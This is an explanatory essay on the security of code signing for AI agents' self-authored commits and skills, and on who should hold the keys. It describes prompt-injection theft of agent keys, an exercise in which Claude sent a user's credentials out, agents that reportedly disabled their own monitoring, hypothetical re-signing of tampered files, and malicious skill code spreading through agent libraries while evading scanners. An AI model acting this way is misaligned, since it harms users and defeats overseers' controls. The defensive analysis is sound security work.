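# Who should hold the keys that certify an AI agent's self-authored code

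## What a signature on code says, and who can make one

Code signing attaches a digital signature to software so that recipients can check which key produced the signature and whether the software has changed since. Microsoft announced a signing scheme for Windows programs in 1996, and Linux distributions such as Debian built similar checks into their package tools, as Kalu and Davis (2025) recount in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*. In those schemes, a person or company wrote the code, and the open problem was getting it to users unaltered.

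AI agents complicate authorship. An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it run commands, edit files and call tools. In figures dated 1 December 2026, the tracker Amplifying (2026) sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) on the code-hosting site GitHub and found a visible mark of an agent on 17.8% of them. Signing such code requires a signing key, the secret used to make a signature. The key's holder could be the agent itself, a reviewer, a hardware device, the user, or the platform that hosts and builds the code. The choice of holder heavily affects what a reader may conclude from the signature.

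### How agents come to write code that lasts

Much agent-written code enters a project as commits, which are recorded changes to the project's files, each with a message and the names of an author and a committer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default adds a line to the message naming Claude as co-author, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counted 7,786,771 public commits with that line over 13 months. Commits by OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, appear under the developer's own GitHub login, and fewer than 2% of them carry any marker, according to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026).

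Agents also keep code as skills, which are stored packages of code or instructions that they can load again in another task. The idea goes back at least to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which describes an agent that played Minecraft by writing programs. GPT-4 wrote a program, the system ran it, and the game's feedback and any error messages went back to GPT-4 for up to four rounds of repair. A second GPT-4 instance then judged whether the program had achieved the task, and only programs it approved went into a library. Each program was filed under a numerical encoding of its description, and for each new task the agent retrieved the five most relevant entries. On four unfamiliar tasks in a fresh world, the agent needed on average 18 to 21 rounds of prompting with the library and 26 to 36 without it.

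Current coding agents work in much the same way, with a looser format. In *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), Anthropic describes a skill as a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, and optionally scripts for the agent to run. It suggests that users ask Claude to save approaches that worked, and looks forward to agents writing and editing skills on their own. According to Nous Research's *Working with Skills*, the agent Hermes can already create and update its own skills, and a folder placed in the right directory becomes available without registration. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that tests each new skill before reusing it. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), every write to the library changes the prompt or program that the agent will run next, so one bad entry can do harm long after the task that produced it.

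Most agent skills are text without scripts. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 84,200 skills on GitHub and found scripts in only 14.6% of them and steps for verifying results in only 35.2%.

Suppose a company's billing program reads the date 03/04/2026 in a supplier's file as 4 March, when the supplier meant 3 April. A developer asks an agent to fix this, and the agent repairs the faulty line and commits the change. The agent also writes a helper function that works out from the rest of a file whether days or months come first, and saves it as a skill because other tasks will involve dates. The commit will go through the project's usual process, while the skill stays in a folder until the agent loads it again, perhaps months later and for someone else.

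### From hash to signature

Signing the helper starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, describes two properties that an approved hash function should have. It should be infeasible to find an input that yields a digest fixed in advance, or to find two different inputs with the same digest. The digest can therefore stand in for the file. Swapping "day" and "month" in one line of the helper, for example, changes the digest.

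The signer also needs a key pair, which consists of a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Write $m$ for the file, $H$ for the hash function, $sk$ for the private key and $pk$ for the public one. The signer computes

$$h = H(m), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, h)$$

and sends the signature $\sigma$ along with the file. The recipient, who holds some file $m'$ that may or may not be the original, hashes it afresh and runs

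$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk, H(m'), \sigma),$$

which returns accept or reject. (One approved family of algorithms, EdDSA, takes the message itself in place of the digest. The logic is the same.) The design goal is that nobody without $sk$ can produce a signature that passes this check on a new message, however many signed messages they have seen.

Another tool looks similar and gives a weaker assurance. HMAC, a keyed-hash message authentication code, uses one secret key $K$ for both making and checking. Its output, the tag, is

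$$T = H\big((K_0 \oplus \mathit{opad}) \,\|\, H((K_0 \oplus \mathit{ipad}) \,\|\, m)\big),$$

where $K_0$ is the key adjusted to a standard length, *ipad* and *opad* are fixed patterns of bits, $\oplus$ combines two strings bit by bit and $\|$ joins them end to end. To check a tag, the recipient computes it again from the same key and compares. So anyone able to check a tag can also make one. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, draw the consequence that the assurance does not transfer to third parties, whereas that of a signature does.

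HMAC is adequate if the agent's own software tags the date helper when saving it and checks the tag when loading it, provided nothing else on the machine can read the key. But a colleague who also wants to check the helper needs the same key, and could then tag a different helper with it. An outsider shown the tag could not tell whether the agent's software or the colleague had made it. With a signature, the colleague needs only the public key, which lets them check signatures but not make them.

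### Four claims behind one badge

GitHub puts a "Verified" badge on a commit when its signature checks out against a known public key. It is easy to read four separate claims into that one word:

1. This key signed these bytes.
2. The bytes have not changed since.
3. Someone approved them.
4. The code behaves well.

A valid signature is mathematical evidence that a particular private key was used to sign the code and that the bytes have not changed since, assuming the algorithms are secure and the key stayed private. It is not evidence that anyone approved the code or that the code behaves well.

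A valid signature shows that code is unchanged since it was signed, not that it is current. If the company signed its date parser last year with the bug in it, that version still verifies today, and an attacker who can serve old files can hand it out again. A signature alone also doesn't provide a trustworthy date. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) describes a separate time stamp authority for that purpose. GitHub keeps its own record of when it checked a signature. As a result, according to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, a commit that once passed keeps its badge even if the owner later revokes the key.

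A valid signature also does not by itself show who owns the key. In NIST's example, anyone can generate a consistent key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. Tying a key to an identity usually requires a certificate, in which an authority that the verifier already trusts signs a statement of who owns the public key. The standard allows the owner to be a person, an organisation, a device or a process, so an agent's software qualifies. It also notes that a third party who generates a key pair for someone else knows the private key, so everyone has to trust that party not to pose as the owner.

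Agents already commit code under humans' names. In a large project to turn a mathematical proof into computer-checkable form, agents running on the researchers' own machines at first inherited those machines' Git credentials and committed as the researchers. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which describes the project, reports explicit agent marks on only 788 of 2,778 commits. If those machines had been set to sign every commit automatically, the signatures would also have pointed to the humans. Giving the agent its own key and certificate would help, but it would not identify the model, since an operator can change the model behind the same software and key. Claude's co-author line does include a model identifier. Signing the commit protects that line from later editing but does not show that it was accurate when signed.

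A signature shows little about the approval procedure behind it. Cooper and colleagues separate the developer, who submits code, from the signer, who manages the key and is supposed to confirm that the developer has the authority to request a signature. The signer may also examine the code, and an organisation can require two or more trusted parties to agree before the system signs. But a signature made after a week of review looks the same as one that a script made in a millisecond. Of 5,291 commits that *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) examined, 4,693 had GitHub's own web account as their committer. GitHub signs automatically for this account when, for example, someone merges a pull request through its website. Such a signature is good evidence that the merge went through GitHub, but finding out whether anyone read the change first requires the project's review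 records.

A signature establishes even less about how the code behaves. If the agent's date helper gets the order of day and month wrong, the signed copy contains the same mistake. Cooper and colleagues list the signing of malicious code among the threats to a signing system, so they do not treat a signature as evidence against malice. *WebAgents* (Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2026) separates signing from permission in a design for distributing agent programs as signed packages. The signature binds the content to a key, the recipient's software keeps its own list of acceptable signers, and the user separately decides what the package may do.

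Text skills pose a problem that scripts do not, because nothing stops a model from skipping a step in a written guide, as *LACUNA* (2026) points out. A signature can fix every word the agent reads without determining what the agent does next. An author's good intentions are also weak evidence of how a skill will behave. Huang and colleagues took 876 changes intended to make skills more secure and ran two publicly available security scanners before and after each. One scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15.2% of the changes and more after 12.5%; for the other, the figures were 10.8% and 7.3%. Scanners miss things, so some real improvements probably went uncounted. Still, evidence about behaviour has to come from examining or running the code, using methods that range from a few tests to a machine-checked proof.

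### Who could sign the repair and the helper

Each possible key holder could sign either item from the date-parsing job, at a different moment and on the strength of different knowledge.

| Key holder | The repair, as a commit | The helper, as a skill |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | signs as it commits | signs as it saves the folder |
| A reviewer | signs after reading the change | signs to admit the helper to a shared library |
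| A hardware device | signs when software sends it the commit | signs when software sends it the folder's digest |
| The user | signs with a personal key | signs before the agent may load the helper again |
| The platform or build service | signs the merge, or the program built from it | signs the package it distributes |

The rows can overlap. A user's key may be stored in a hardware device, and an agent working in the user's terminal may be able to sign with that key without reading it. Key custody therefore covers who or what can get a signature from a key, not just who knows the secret.

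How often the code changes also matters, because any edit invalidates the signature and the new version needs another. Huang and colleagues studied skills with more than three commits and found that 83.1% of successive changes came within a week of the previous one. An agent or a build service can easily sign that often, but a human reviewer who has to read every version may start signing without reading.

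### The case for signing anyway

So little follows from a signature that signing may not seem worth the effort. Kalu and Davis discuss a version of this doubt that predates agents. Most developers get their packages from a few central registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, which now authenticate publishers and keep audit logs. If the registry is secure, a signature on each package seems redundant.

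They answer that a registry's controls no longer protect a package once it leaves the registry. They count the parties a recipient has to rely on. There are two when a producer hands software directly to a user over a trusted connection, and signing is then optional. A registry makes three. Mirrors, company caches and transfers to offline networks add a fourth, outside the registry's control, and here they regard signing as the main defence. A checksum, which is just a published digest, is not a substitute because it verifies the content but not its origin. They also doubt that registries are secure enough for the objection to hold, citing a 2013 break-in at RubyGems.org, the registry for the Ruby language, and a 2016 bug there that made it possible to replace certain packages.

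By their account, AI systems add another boundary, between the agent and the people who use its output. An agent may suggest or fetch a compromised package. It may also make up a plausible package name that an attacker has registered in anticipation, a trick known as slopsquatting. Signatures would let the agent check each component automatically before including it. They would also leave a record that others can audit and make it harder to impersonate a known publisher.

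This position paper reports no measurements, and its passage on AI concerns code that agents fetch. With some adjustment, the argument also applies to code that agents write. While the date helper stays in one agent's folder, there is hardly any boundary between its author and its user, so by Kalu and Davis's reasoning signing is close to optional. But they also hold that signing is necessary where trust has to persist over time, and an agent saves a skill to use it later. Between saving and loading, any program with write access to the folder can alter the helper. If a colleague copies the helper to another machine, the first machine's record of its origin stays behind unless it is copied with the file.

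The benefit depends on the recipient knowing which key to expect. An attacker can register a look-alike package and sign it with their own key. The signature will be valid, so an agent that checks only for validity will install the package.

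## When the agent holds the signing key

In the simplest arrangement, the agent's software generates a key pair, keeps the private key in an ordinary file, signs the code the agent writes, and checks the signature the next time the agent loads that code. Nobody else has to take part. Several small tools already work roughly this way.

### A key in a file

mcp.directory's *skillsign* documents a short Python program that signs whole skill folders, so it fits the date helper well. The program generates a key pair for Ed25519, one of the EdDSA algorithms, and saves the private key in the user's home directory. To sign a folder, it hashes every file and lists the results in a manifest. For files $f_1, \dots, f_n$ at paths $p_1, \dots, p_n$, with $sk_A$ as the agent's private key, this amounts to

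$$M = \big[(p_1, H(f_1)), \dots, (p_n, H(f_n))\big], \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_A, M).$$

The manifest $M$ and the signature $\sigma$ go into a subfolder of the skill. To verify the skill, the program hashes the files again, compares the digests with those in $M$ and checks $\sigma$. If someone has swapped "day" and "month" in the helper's script, the program reports that file as modified. Because $M$ also lists paths, the program reports added and removed files too.

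The program keeps a list of public keys that the user trusts, and it can show everyone who has signed a folder, in order. ClawHub, a registry for agent skills, scanned it for security problems and, on its *Skillsign* page, recommends comparing the actual public key with the trusted ones and making the signature cover the signer's details and the time of signing. Without those changes, a passing check is good evidence about the files but weaker evidence about who signed them and when.

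Toolmark, described in *Ed25519 signing for AI agent skills*, also keeps its private key in the home directory, but the agent's software verifies a skill at installation, before any of it reaches the model. According to *Agent Identity*, the agent program Missy signs the log of what the agent did instead of signing code. Each installation creates an Ed25519 key on its first run and lets only the account running Missy read the key file.

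### What the agent's own key is good for

The scheme detects changes by anyone without the key, such as a colleague with access to a shared drive or the operator of a website that hosts a copy of the skill. It usually doesn't detect changes by malware on the developer's own laptop. File permissions like Missy's keep out other accounts, but programs normally run under the account of the person who started them, so a program that can alter the date helper can often read the key too. According to ClawHub, skillsign leaves its key files unencrypted. The scheme therefore protects a skill that is copied to other machines much better than one that stays where the agent wrote it.

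A separate key also distinguishes the agent's work from its owner's. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists the lack of this distinction among four recurring failures in how agents use credentials. In *Sandboxing coding agents*, Lee (2026) describes creating a key that only coding agents use and registering it with GitHub for signing but not for logging in. Anyone who obtained the key could get a "Verified" badge on a commit in Lee's name but could not use it to open Lee's repositories. The agents' commits also carry the author name "Micah Lee (agent)". Readers of GitHub's website can still miss the difference, because they have to click on the badge to see which key was used.

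If one of these agents misbehaves, Lee can remove the agents' key and keep signing with a personal one. Missy's documentation gives a similarly short procedure for replacing a key: delete the file and restart the program. The new key has a new fingerprint (a hash of the public key, used to identify the agent), which must then be added to every outside system that checks the signatures.

Separate keys distinguish two agents only if neither can read the other's key file. *How We Discovered That AI Agents Can’t Be Trusted With Keys* (Jorgensen, 2026) describes an agent that ran in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the file system, and had a key file for posting on Nostr, a social network where the key is the account. A second agent, Claude Code, ran outside the container under Jorgensen's own account and could read the same file. A post with a valid signature could therefore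 have come from either agent.

*MemLineage* (2026) takes a middle course for what agents write to memory. The program that runs the agent holds keys for the user, the agent and any outside tool with permission to write, and signs entries with them. The agent's own notes can then carry a different signature from the user's instructions. But the design assumes that the program manages the keys properly, so it doesn't answer who should hold them.

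The agent can also sign while nobody is watching. Lee unlocks the agents' key with a passphrase at the start of a session. In a test, the agent then made a signed commit and opened a pull request in 30 seconds without asking for permission.

### Copied keys

A signature from the agent's key can mislead in three ways. Someone may copy the key and sign with it elsewhere, the agent may sign something it should not, or the agent may sign, in good faith, code that is wrong or harmful. Better storage can prevent copying, but it does not stop the agent from misusing the key or improve the code it signs.

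*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) points out that key files are easy to copy because any tool the agent calls can read the same files as the agent. A prompt injection (text that causes the agent to follow someone else's instructions) in an email or web page may be enough to expose the key. Software vaults and similar tools can keep the key off the disk, but in the arrangements the paper reviews, the key still enters the computer's memory at some point, and a sufficiently privileged program can read it there.

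Two reports from early 2026 concern OpenClaw, a widely used framework for personal agents. Sambrook and Sovio write that it lost private keys "in under five minutes" to an injection by email. They appear to be describing a demonstration. According to Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched*, Matvey Kukuy, the chief executive of Archestra.AI, used an email to extract a private key from a computer running OpenClaw. This is good evidence that the weakness exists, but not that keys have been stolen from ordinary users.

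In the other report, which involves a real victim, the security firm Hudson Rock found that malware on an infected machine had taken OpenClaw's configuration files, including a private key that the device used for pairing and for signing messages. A thief could use the key to pose as the victim's device. Hudson Rock's technology chief told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf program in circulation since 2018. It had no component aimed at OpenClaw and collected files with promising names and extensions. Hudson Rock does not describe the key as one for signing code, and a single case does not show how common such thefts are. Still, a code-signing key in the same folder would probably have been taken too.

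The Nx theft of August 2025 was far larger. Attackers published malicious versions of packages belonging to Nx, a popular build tool. On computers that installed them, the malware collected credentials and posted them in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. Ganesan reports 2,349 credentials stolen from 1,079 developer machines, which matches the summary by GitGuardian (2025), a company that scans for leaked secrets. The body of GitGuardian's report also lists 2,349 distinct secrets, but it gives 1,079 as the number of repositories with at least one secret, and a machine that ran the malware twice could have produced two repositories.

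The number of victims was also probably higher. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by Wiz, another security company, counts over 1,700 users with leaked secrets and over 2,000 unique secrets that Wiz or others had verified. The most common secrets in GitGuardian's data were credentials for GitHub, npm, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI. The malware also looked for SSH private keys, which developers use to log in to servers and some, like Lee, also use to sign commits. Neither report counts how many of the stolen keys could sign code.

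Most of the attack didn't depend on fooling an agent, because the malware could read files directly. The malware also asked AI tools on the victims' machines to search for interesting files and list them. GitGuardian found that it tried this on 366 systems but got a list on only 95, partly because many of the tools refused. Such refusals can stop a misled agent from exposing a key, but they can't stop malware on the same machine from reading it. Ganesan accordingly identifies the root cause as the storage of tokens and keys on disk, where any local process could read them.

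Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens in Wiz's data still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub removed the repositories that exposed them. The share fell to roughly 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. Being able to revoke an agent's key separately is therefore of limited use until someone notices the theft and acts.

Stolen signing keys also leave more to clean up than stolen tokens. A revoked token is useless to the thief, but after a company revokes a signing key, it still has to decide which existing signatures to trust. A signature alone doesn't reliably show when it was made, so the thief can backdate new forgeries. Unless an independent record shows which skills existed before the theft, somebody has to review every skill signed with that key. Giving each agent its own key limits that review to one agent's skills.

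A key can leak without anyone trying to steal it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) lists the places where a secret can end up once it enters the model's context, including the saved conversation, execution traces and messages to other agents. Jorgensen's account, which two AI agents drafted and Jorgensen checked, describes two accidental leaks. Jorgensen had decided to move the key into a separate program that signs on request. While building that program, Claude Code ran a command to check that the key was there, and the command printed ten of the key's characters. Five of those were a standard prefix, so the leak did no practical harm. Then a software library failed to decode the key and included all of it in an error message, which went into a system log that the agent could read.

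A separate signing program would have kept the key out of the agent's files, and a hardware device would have kept it out of the computer's memory too. In either case, the agent could still request signatures.

### Signatures the agent should not have made

Suppose a supplier's file contains text that leads the agent to save an altered version of the date helper. In the simplest scheme, the agent's software automatically signs everything the agent saves, including this altered version. The signature is therefore valid at the next load, and the altered code passes the check that was meant to catch tampering.

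Security researchers call a component in this position a confused deputy, meaning one that has authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks it. Sambrook and Sovio argue that the problem remains when the key moves into hardware, since the device cannot distinguish a request the operator wants from one that came from a malicious document. Lee's arrangement has the same problem. The agents' key stays outside their sandbox (the closed-off environment in which they run), but an agent inside can get any commit it makes signed. Lee limits the damage by giving each agent access to a single repository and by reviewing its pull requests.

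Ganesan notes that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process requested a signature, so malware on the same machine as the signing program might get one by requesting it. This is still better than having the key stolen, because a thief with a copy can sign anywhere until someone revokes the key. Malware that has to request each signature needs continued access to the machine, and the signing program can limit and record its requests.

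An agent can also misuse a signing key without an attacker's involvement. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent with a signing key could make a similar misjudgement about its own skills. If the date helper failed verification during a task, the agent might sign the changed file again as the quickest fix. This would clear the error but also remove the evidence that somebody had altered the file.

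Ganesan describes the general weakness as safeguards that run inside the process they are supposed to constrain. In the simplest scheme, both signing and checking run inside that process. Missy's documentation claims "non-repudiation" for its logs, meaning that the agent could not later deny an action it had signed for, but also warns that the key file is enough to forge a signature. An investigator can use the log to rule out changes by an outsider without the key, but not to settle a dispute in which the agent, its operator or another program under the same account is a suspect.

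### Honest signatures on bad code

*Ed25519 signing for AI agent skills* states that "signing proves authorship, not safety." If the agent gets the date format wrong in good faith, its signature covers the mistake, as any other key holder's would.

Neither keeping the key elsewhere nor defending against prompt injection would prevent this mistake, because it was there before the helper was signed. The agent's software could refuse to sign the helper until it passes some tests, which would help if the tests are good. But if the same agent writes the tests, it may repeat the same misunderstanding, for example by testing the helper only on files that put the day first.

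### The case for giving the agent no key

Some designers conclude that an agent should have no signing key. SBO3L is a service that checks agents' requests against a policy, and its *Signing model* states the rule as "the agent never signs." The service signs a receipt for each decision and an entry in an audit log, and the agent only receives these signatures. The documentation argues that an agent with a key can do as much damage as a wallet, which is the risk the service exists to remove. An automated test searches the code of SBO3L's demonstration agents for signing keys on every run and fails if it finds any.

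That test checks the agents' code but not what the agents can access. One of SBO3L's three key storage options is a file that only its owner's account can read. If the agent runs under the same account, it can read the key, and the rule doesn't hold in practice.

Anthropic enforces the separation more strictly in the web version of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the agent works in a sandbox, with Git credentials and signing keys kept outside. To send code to GitHub, the agent presents a credential of limited scope to a proxy, a program that passes requests on. The proxy attaches the real token only after checking the credential and the request, including whether the code is going to the permitted branch. GitHub follows the same principle for agents in automated workflows. According to its *Under the hood* (2026), GitHub wanted these agents to have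 "zero access to secrets" from the start, because a misled agent can search configuration files, keys and logs and publish what it finds.

The main reason for the rule is that it works regardless of why something went wrong. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leave it, whether the threat comes from the user, an attacker or a model that has found an unexpected way to finish its task. Training makes models harder to mislead, but they can still be misled. On one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses.

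The figures were much worse when the harmful instruction came from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Defences against injected text could not detect the attack because the user had typed the request. Anthropic concludes that only limits on what the agent can read and where it can send data would have helped. A signing key in a readable file would have been just as exposed.

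A less strict version of the rule lets the agent request signatures but not read the key, as in Lee's and Jorgensen's arrangements. This addresses copying of the key but does little about misuse. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) traces the underlying fault to "placing long-lived authority inside a compromise-prone runtime", and recommends a separate signer and approval through another channel whenever the agent needs more authority. Keys that expire after one task would also limit the damage, but they suit logins better than skills. A skill's signature must still be verifiable months later, so someone would have to track which expired keys to accept.

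The rule has drawbacks, and GitHub calls the choice a fundamental trade-off between security and utility. A coding agent needs compilers, scripts and the contents of the repository, which are on the same machine as the secrets. GitHub therefore hides selected folders and lets the agent read the machine's other files but not change them, except where its work requires it. An agent without secrets could still flood a project with pointless pull requests, so GitHub holds everything the agent tries to publish until the agent has finished, then filters it.

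Each of these designs also adds a component that everyone has to trust. In Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork, the credentials stayed outside the agent's environment, but a custom proxy allowed all traffic to Anthropic's own servers. Someone reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's account. Anthropic fixed the proxy and says that, in its experience, the standard isolation tools worked while the parts it had built itself failed.

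Removing the agent's key also removes a simple way to tell whose work is whose, though other methods can partly replace it. Claude Cowork gives each session a limited token that Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's credentials. Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should eventually have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, and suggests the answer may be a blend of the two.

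Ganesan's design goes further and has a separate program record each action it authorises. The record is signed with that program's own key, "never by the agent". The design would produce a good record of the agent pushing a commit, since that requires a credential. Saving the date helper to a local folder doesn't require one, so the record would depend on a report from the agent's own software, and the design would label it as such. Ganesan has not yet built a full version.

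*AgenticOS* (2026) proposes letting agents write skills but not admit them to the system. The agent drafts the skill, its tests and a declaration of the inputs, outputs, network access and tools it needs. The operating system then checks for forbidden functions and undeclared effects, and signs the skill only after approval. The stated aim is to stop agents from giving themselves new powers by writing new skills. A key that the agent holds in a file can't prevent this, because the agent can use it to sign its own skills.

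## When a reviewer's key decides which agent-written code is reused

A company can give the signing key to a curator, a reviewer outside the agent, instead of letting the agent sign its own skills. The curator's signature admits code to a trusted library. The agent can still write any code, but it can reuse only what the curator has signed. The best evidence for this rule comes from a study in which agents filled their own libraries with harmful code.

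### How harmful code becomes the agent's own

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, gave coding agents a shared library of 232 ordinary programming helpers and planted eight malicious skills among them. All the skills were programs, not written guides. The agent had to write a reusable tool for each of 153 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. The agent's software first found the five skills whose descriptions best matched the task and showed the model their source code. The agent then wrote a new skill, ran it and saved it to the library. It could read the retrieved skills but not call them, so harmful code could spread only by copying.

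All six models saved new skills containing the harmful code, in anywhere from 20.3% of tasks for GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7 to 41.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nearly all of these copies also ran, inside a sandbox with fake credentials. When the researchers removed the harmful parts from the eight skills, the agents copied from them in only 0.7% to 13.7% of tasks. The search doesn't involve the model, so it returned at least one planted skill in 78.4% of tasks for every model. GPT-OSS then copied the harmful code in 25.9% of those tasks, and DeepSeek in 53.3%.

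Suppose the company's library held a malicious skill for reading supplier files. An agent that modeled the date helper on it could copy the harmful part along with the useful one. The helper would then tell days from months correctly but also leak the company's credentials.

Wu and colleagues wrote the planted skills so that agents would copy them, but DeepSeek also copied harmful code from plain malicious skills in 11.1% of tasks. With one planted skill instead of eight, its rate was still 19.6%. But the rate would probably be lower in a public marketplace with tens of thousands of skills, since it rose to 60.1% when the researchers cut the library's ordinary helpers from 232 to 64. The main experiments also left out the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

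The researchers then deleted the planted skills and ran the agents for five more rounds of the same 153 tasks. After each round, they replaced half of the library with skills the agents had just written. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the infection rate climbed from about 35% to 68%, although the agent itself had written every infected skill still in the library. The rate rose slightly with Gemma-4, to 29.4%, and stayed roughly level with Devstral. It halved with GPT-OSS and fell almost to zero with DeepSeek and MiniMax.

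Replacing half the library each round favours spread. In a separate test with DeepSeek, where the planted skills stayed in place, the rate did not grow when the researchers replaced only a quarter. Still, the Qwen3 result shows that removing a malicious skill from a registry may come too late. An attack also need not rely on retrieved code, since *SkillJack* (2026) reports that agents can turn poisoned records of past interactions into lasting skills.

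### Why the infection lasted in some libraries

To explain the differences, Wu and colleagues borrow a model that epidemiologists use for outbreaks. On average, each infected skill leads to $\rho$ new infected skills in the next round, where

$$\rho = c \cdot q \cdot \phi.$$

Here $c$ is the copy rate, the chance that the agent copies the harmful code after retrieving the skill. The retrieval count $q$ is the number of tasks per round for which the search returns the skill. The persistence $\phi$ is the share of newly written skills that enter the next round's library. If $Z_0$ skills are infected at the start, the expected number of infected skills after $t$ rounds in the model is $Z_0\,\rho^t$. The infection dies out if $\rho$ is below 1 and can grow if it is above 1.

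For Qwen3, the measured values give

$$\rho = 0.442 \times 18.25 \times 0.910 \approx 7.3.$$

By this estimate, one infected skill would lead to about seven in the next round and more than 20,000 after five rounds, even though the library held only about 240 skills. But the infection rate grew by a factor of only 1.145 per round. Part of this gap arises because the rate started near 35% and cannot exceed 100%, which limited its average growth over five rounds to a factor of about 1.24 per round. The researchers also measured $q$ by adding one infected skill at a time to the original library, whereas in the later rounds many infected skills competed for the same five places in the search results.

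The formula is a poor forecasting tool. Wu and colleagues put its overshoot at roughly tenfold across the models, with figures ranging from about 1.5 times for GPT-OSS to 12 times for DeepSeek. It also often gets the direction wrong. It gives a value above 1, which predicts growth, for all six models, but the infection grew in only two.

Retrieval matters so much because the three factors multiply. If $q$ is zero, $\rho$ is zero too, however readily the model copies. DeepSeek had copied more readily than any other model in the main experiment, but once the planted skills were gone, the search returned none of its infected skills in 765 attempts (153 tasks in each of five rounds). The same happened with MiniMax, and these were the two models whose infections collapsed. Other skills in the library probably crowded the infected ones out of the search results, though the researchers have not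 confirmed which skills did so. A library's owner could produce the same result deliberately by keeping agent-written skills out of the search.

### Why checks on the original skill miss the copy

Most defences inspect what an attacker submits to a registry or watch for calls to known malicious skills. Both miss the agent's copy, because nobody submitted it and the agent chose its name. When Wu and colleagues put the names of all the planted skills on a blocklist, it flagged none of the 275 infected copies.

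They also prove a general limit. If a defence looks only at the attacker's submissions and at calls to skills by name, the one thing it can do is stop the agent from seeing a planted skill. Once the agent has seen the skill, the chance of copying is the same with the defence as without it:

$$\Pr[\text{copy} \mid \text{seen, defence}] = \Pr[\text{copy} \mid \text{seen, no defence}].$$

The proof compares two runs with the same task, retrieved skills and random choices by the model. The defence changes none of these, so the agent writes the same new skill in both runs.

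A scanner that reads the new skill falls outside this theorem and could in principle catch the copy, but the scanners tested did badly. Bandit, a security scanner for Python, caught 85% of the infected copies but also flagged 19% of the clean skills that agents had written. A one-line change to the harmful code cut Bandit's catch rate to 7%. One AI classifier caught 2% of the copies, and another caught 11% but flagged 43% of the clean skills.

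Signing everything the agent saves would make matters worse, because the signature would correctly mark the infected date helper as the agent's own work. A company that accepted only skills signed by its own agents would reject the attacker's original but accept the infected copy.

The signature also doesn't link the new skill to the original. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries that change over time, recommends logging every operation that adds, refines, merges, splits or removes a skill. If the log also listed the skills the agent retrieved while writing each new one, a company that discovered a malicious skill could look for others likely derived from it.

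### A library with two levels

Wu and colleagues propose dividing the library into two levels. When the agent saves the date helper, its software puts the helper in a quarantine level that the search function ignores. Later tasks can retrieve skills only from the indexed level, which a curator controls.

To admit a skill $s$, the curator, whose public key is $pk_C$, signs the skill's full record $r_s$, which consists of its name, description, code, metadata and registration time. The curator also enters the skill's identifier and storage location in a log $\mathcal{L}_C$, to which entries can be added but from which none can be deleted. The search function returns the skill only if

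$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk_C, H(r_s), \sigma_s) = \text{accept} \quad \text{and} \quad (\mathit{id}_s, \mathit{loc}_s) \in \mathcal{L}_C.$$

The signature covers the description as well as the code, which matters because the search matches descriptions to tasks. If only the code were signed, someone could change an approved skill's description so that it turned up in tasks for which nobody had approved it.

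Wu and colleagues then prove that an infected skill written by an agent has only a negligible chance of being retrieved later. The result holds for any model and any way of writing the planted skills, given five assumptions:

1. The search function returns only entries that carry a valid curator signature and appear in the curator's log.
2. The agent cannot use the curator's key, add entries to the log or induce the curator to sign skills that agents wrote.
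3. Agent-written skills go only into quarantine and stay there for the whole period that the theorem covers.
4. Any malicious skill already in the indexed level got there in a way that the theorem does not address, such as a mistake by the curator.
5. The search function is the only route from the library to the model. Quarantined code does not reach the model through error messages, debug output, conversation history or memory summaries.

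The other routes to quarantined code are hard to close off. In Jorgensen's account, an error message put an entire private key into a log that the agent could read, and quarantined code could leak the same way. A coding agent that can read the machine's files might also open the quarantine folder directly, so the folder needs its own access controls.

### Unforgeability and the proof

The proof relies on a standard property of signature schemes called existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack. Cryptographers define it with a game. An attacker receives the public key and may ask the signer to sign any messages at all. Call the set of those messages $Q$. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature $\sigma^*$ on some message $m^*$ that is not in $Q$. The scheme is unforgeable if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

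$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Verify}(pk, H(m^*), \sigma^*) = \text{accept} \ \text{and}\ m^* \notin Q\big] \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

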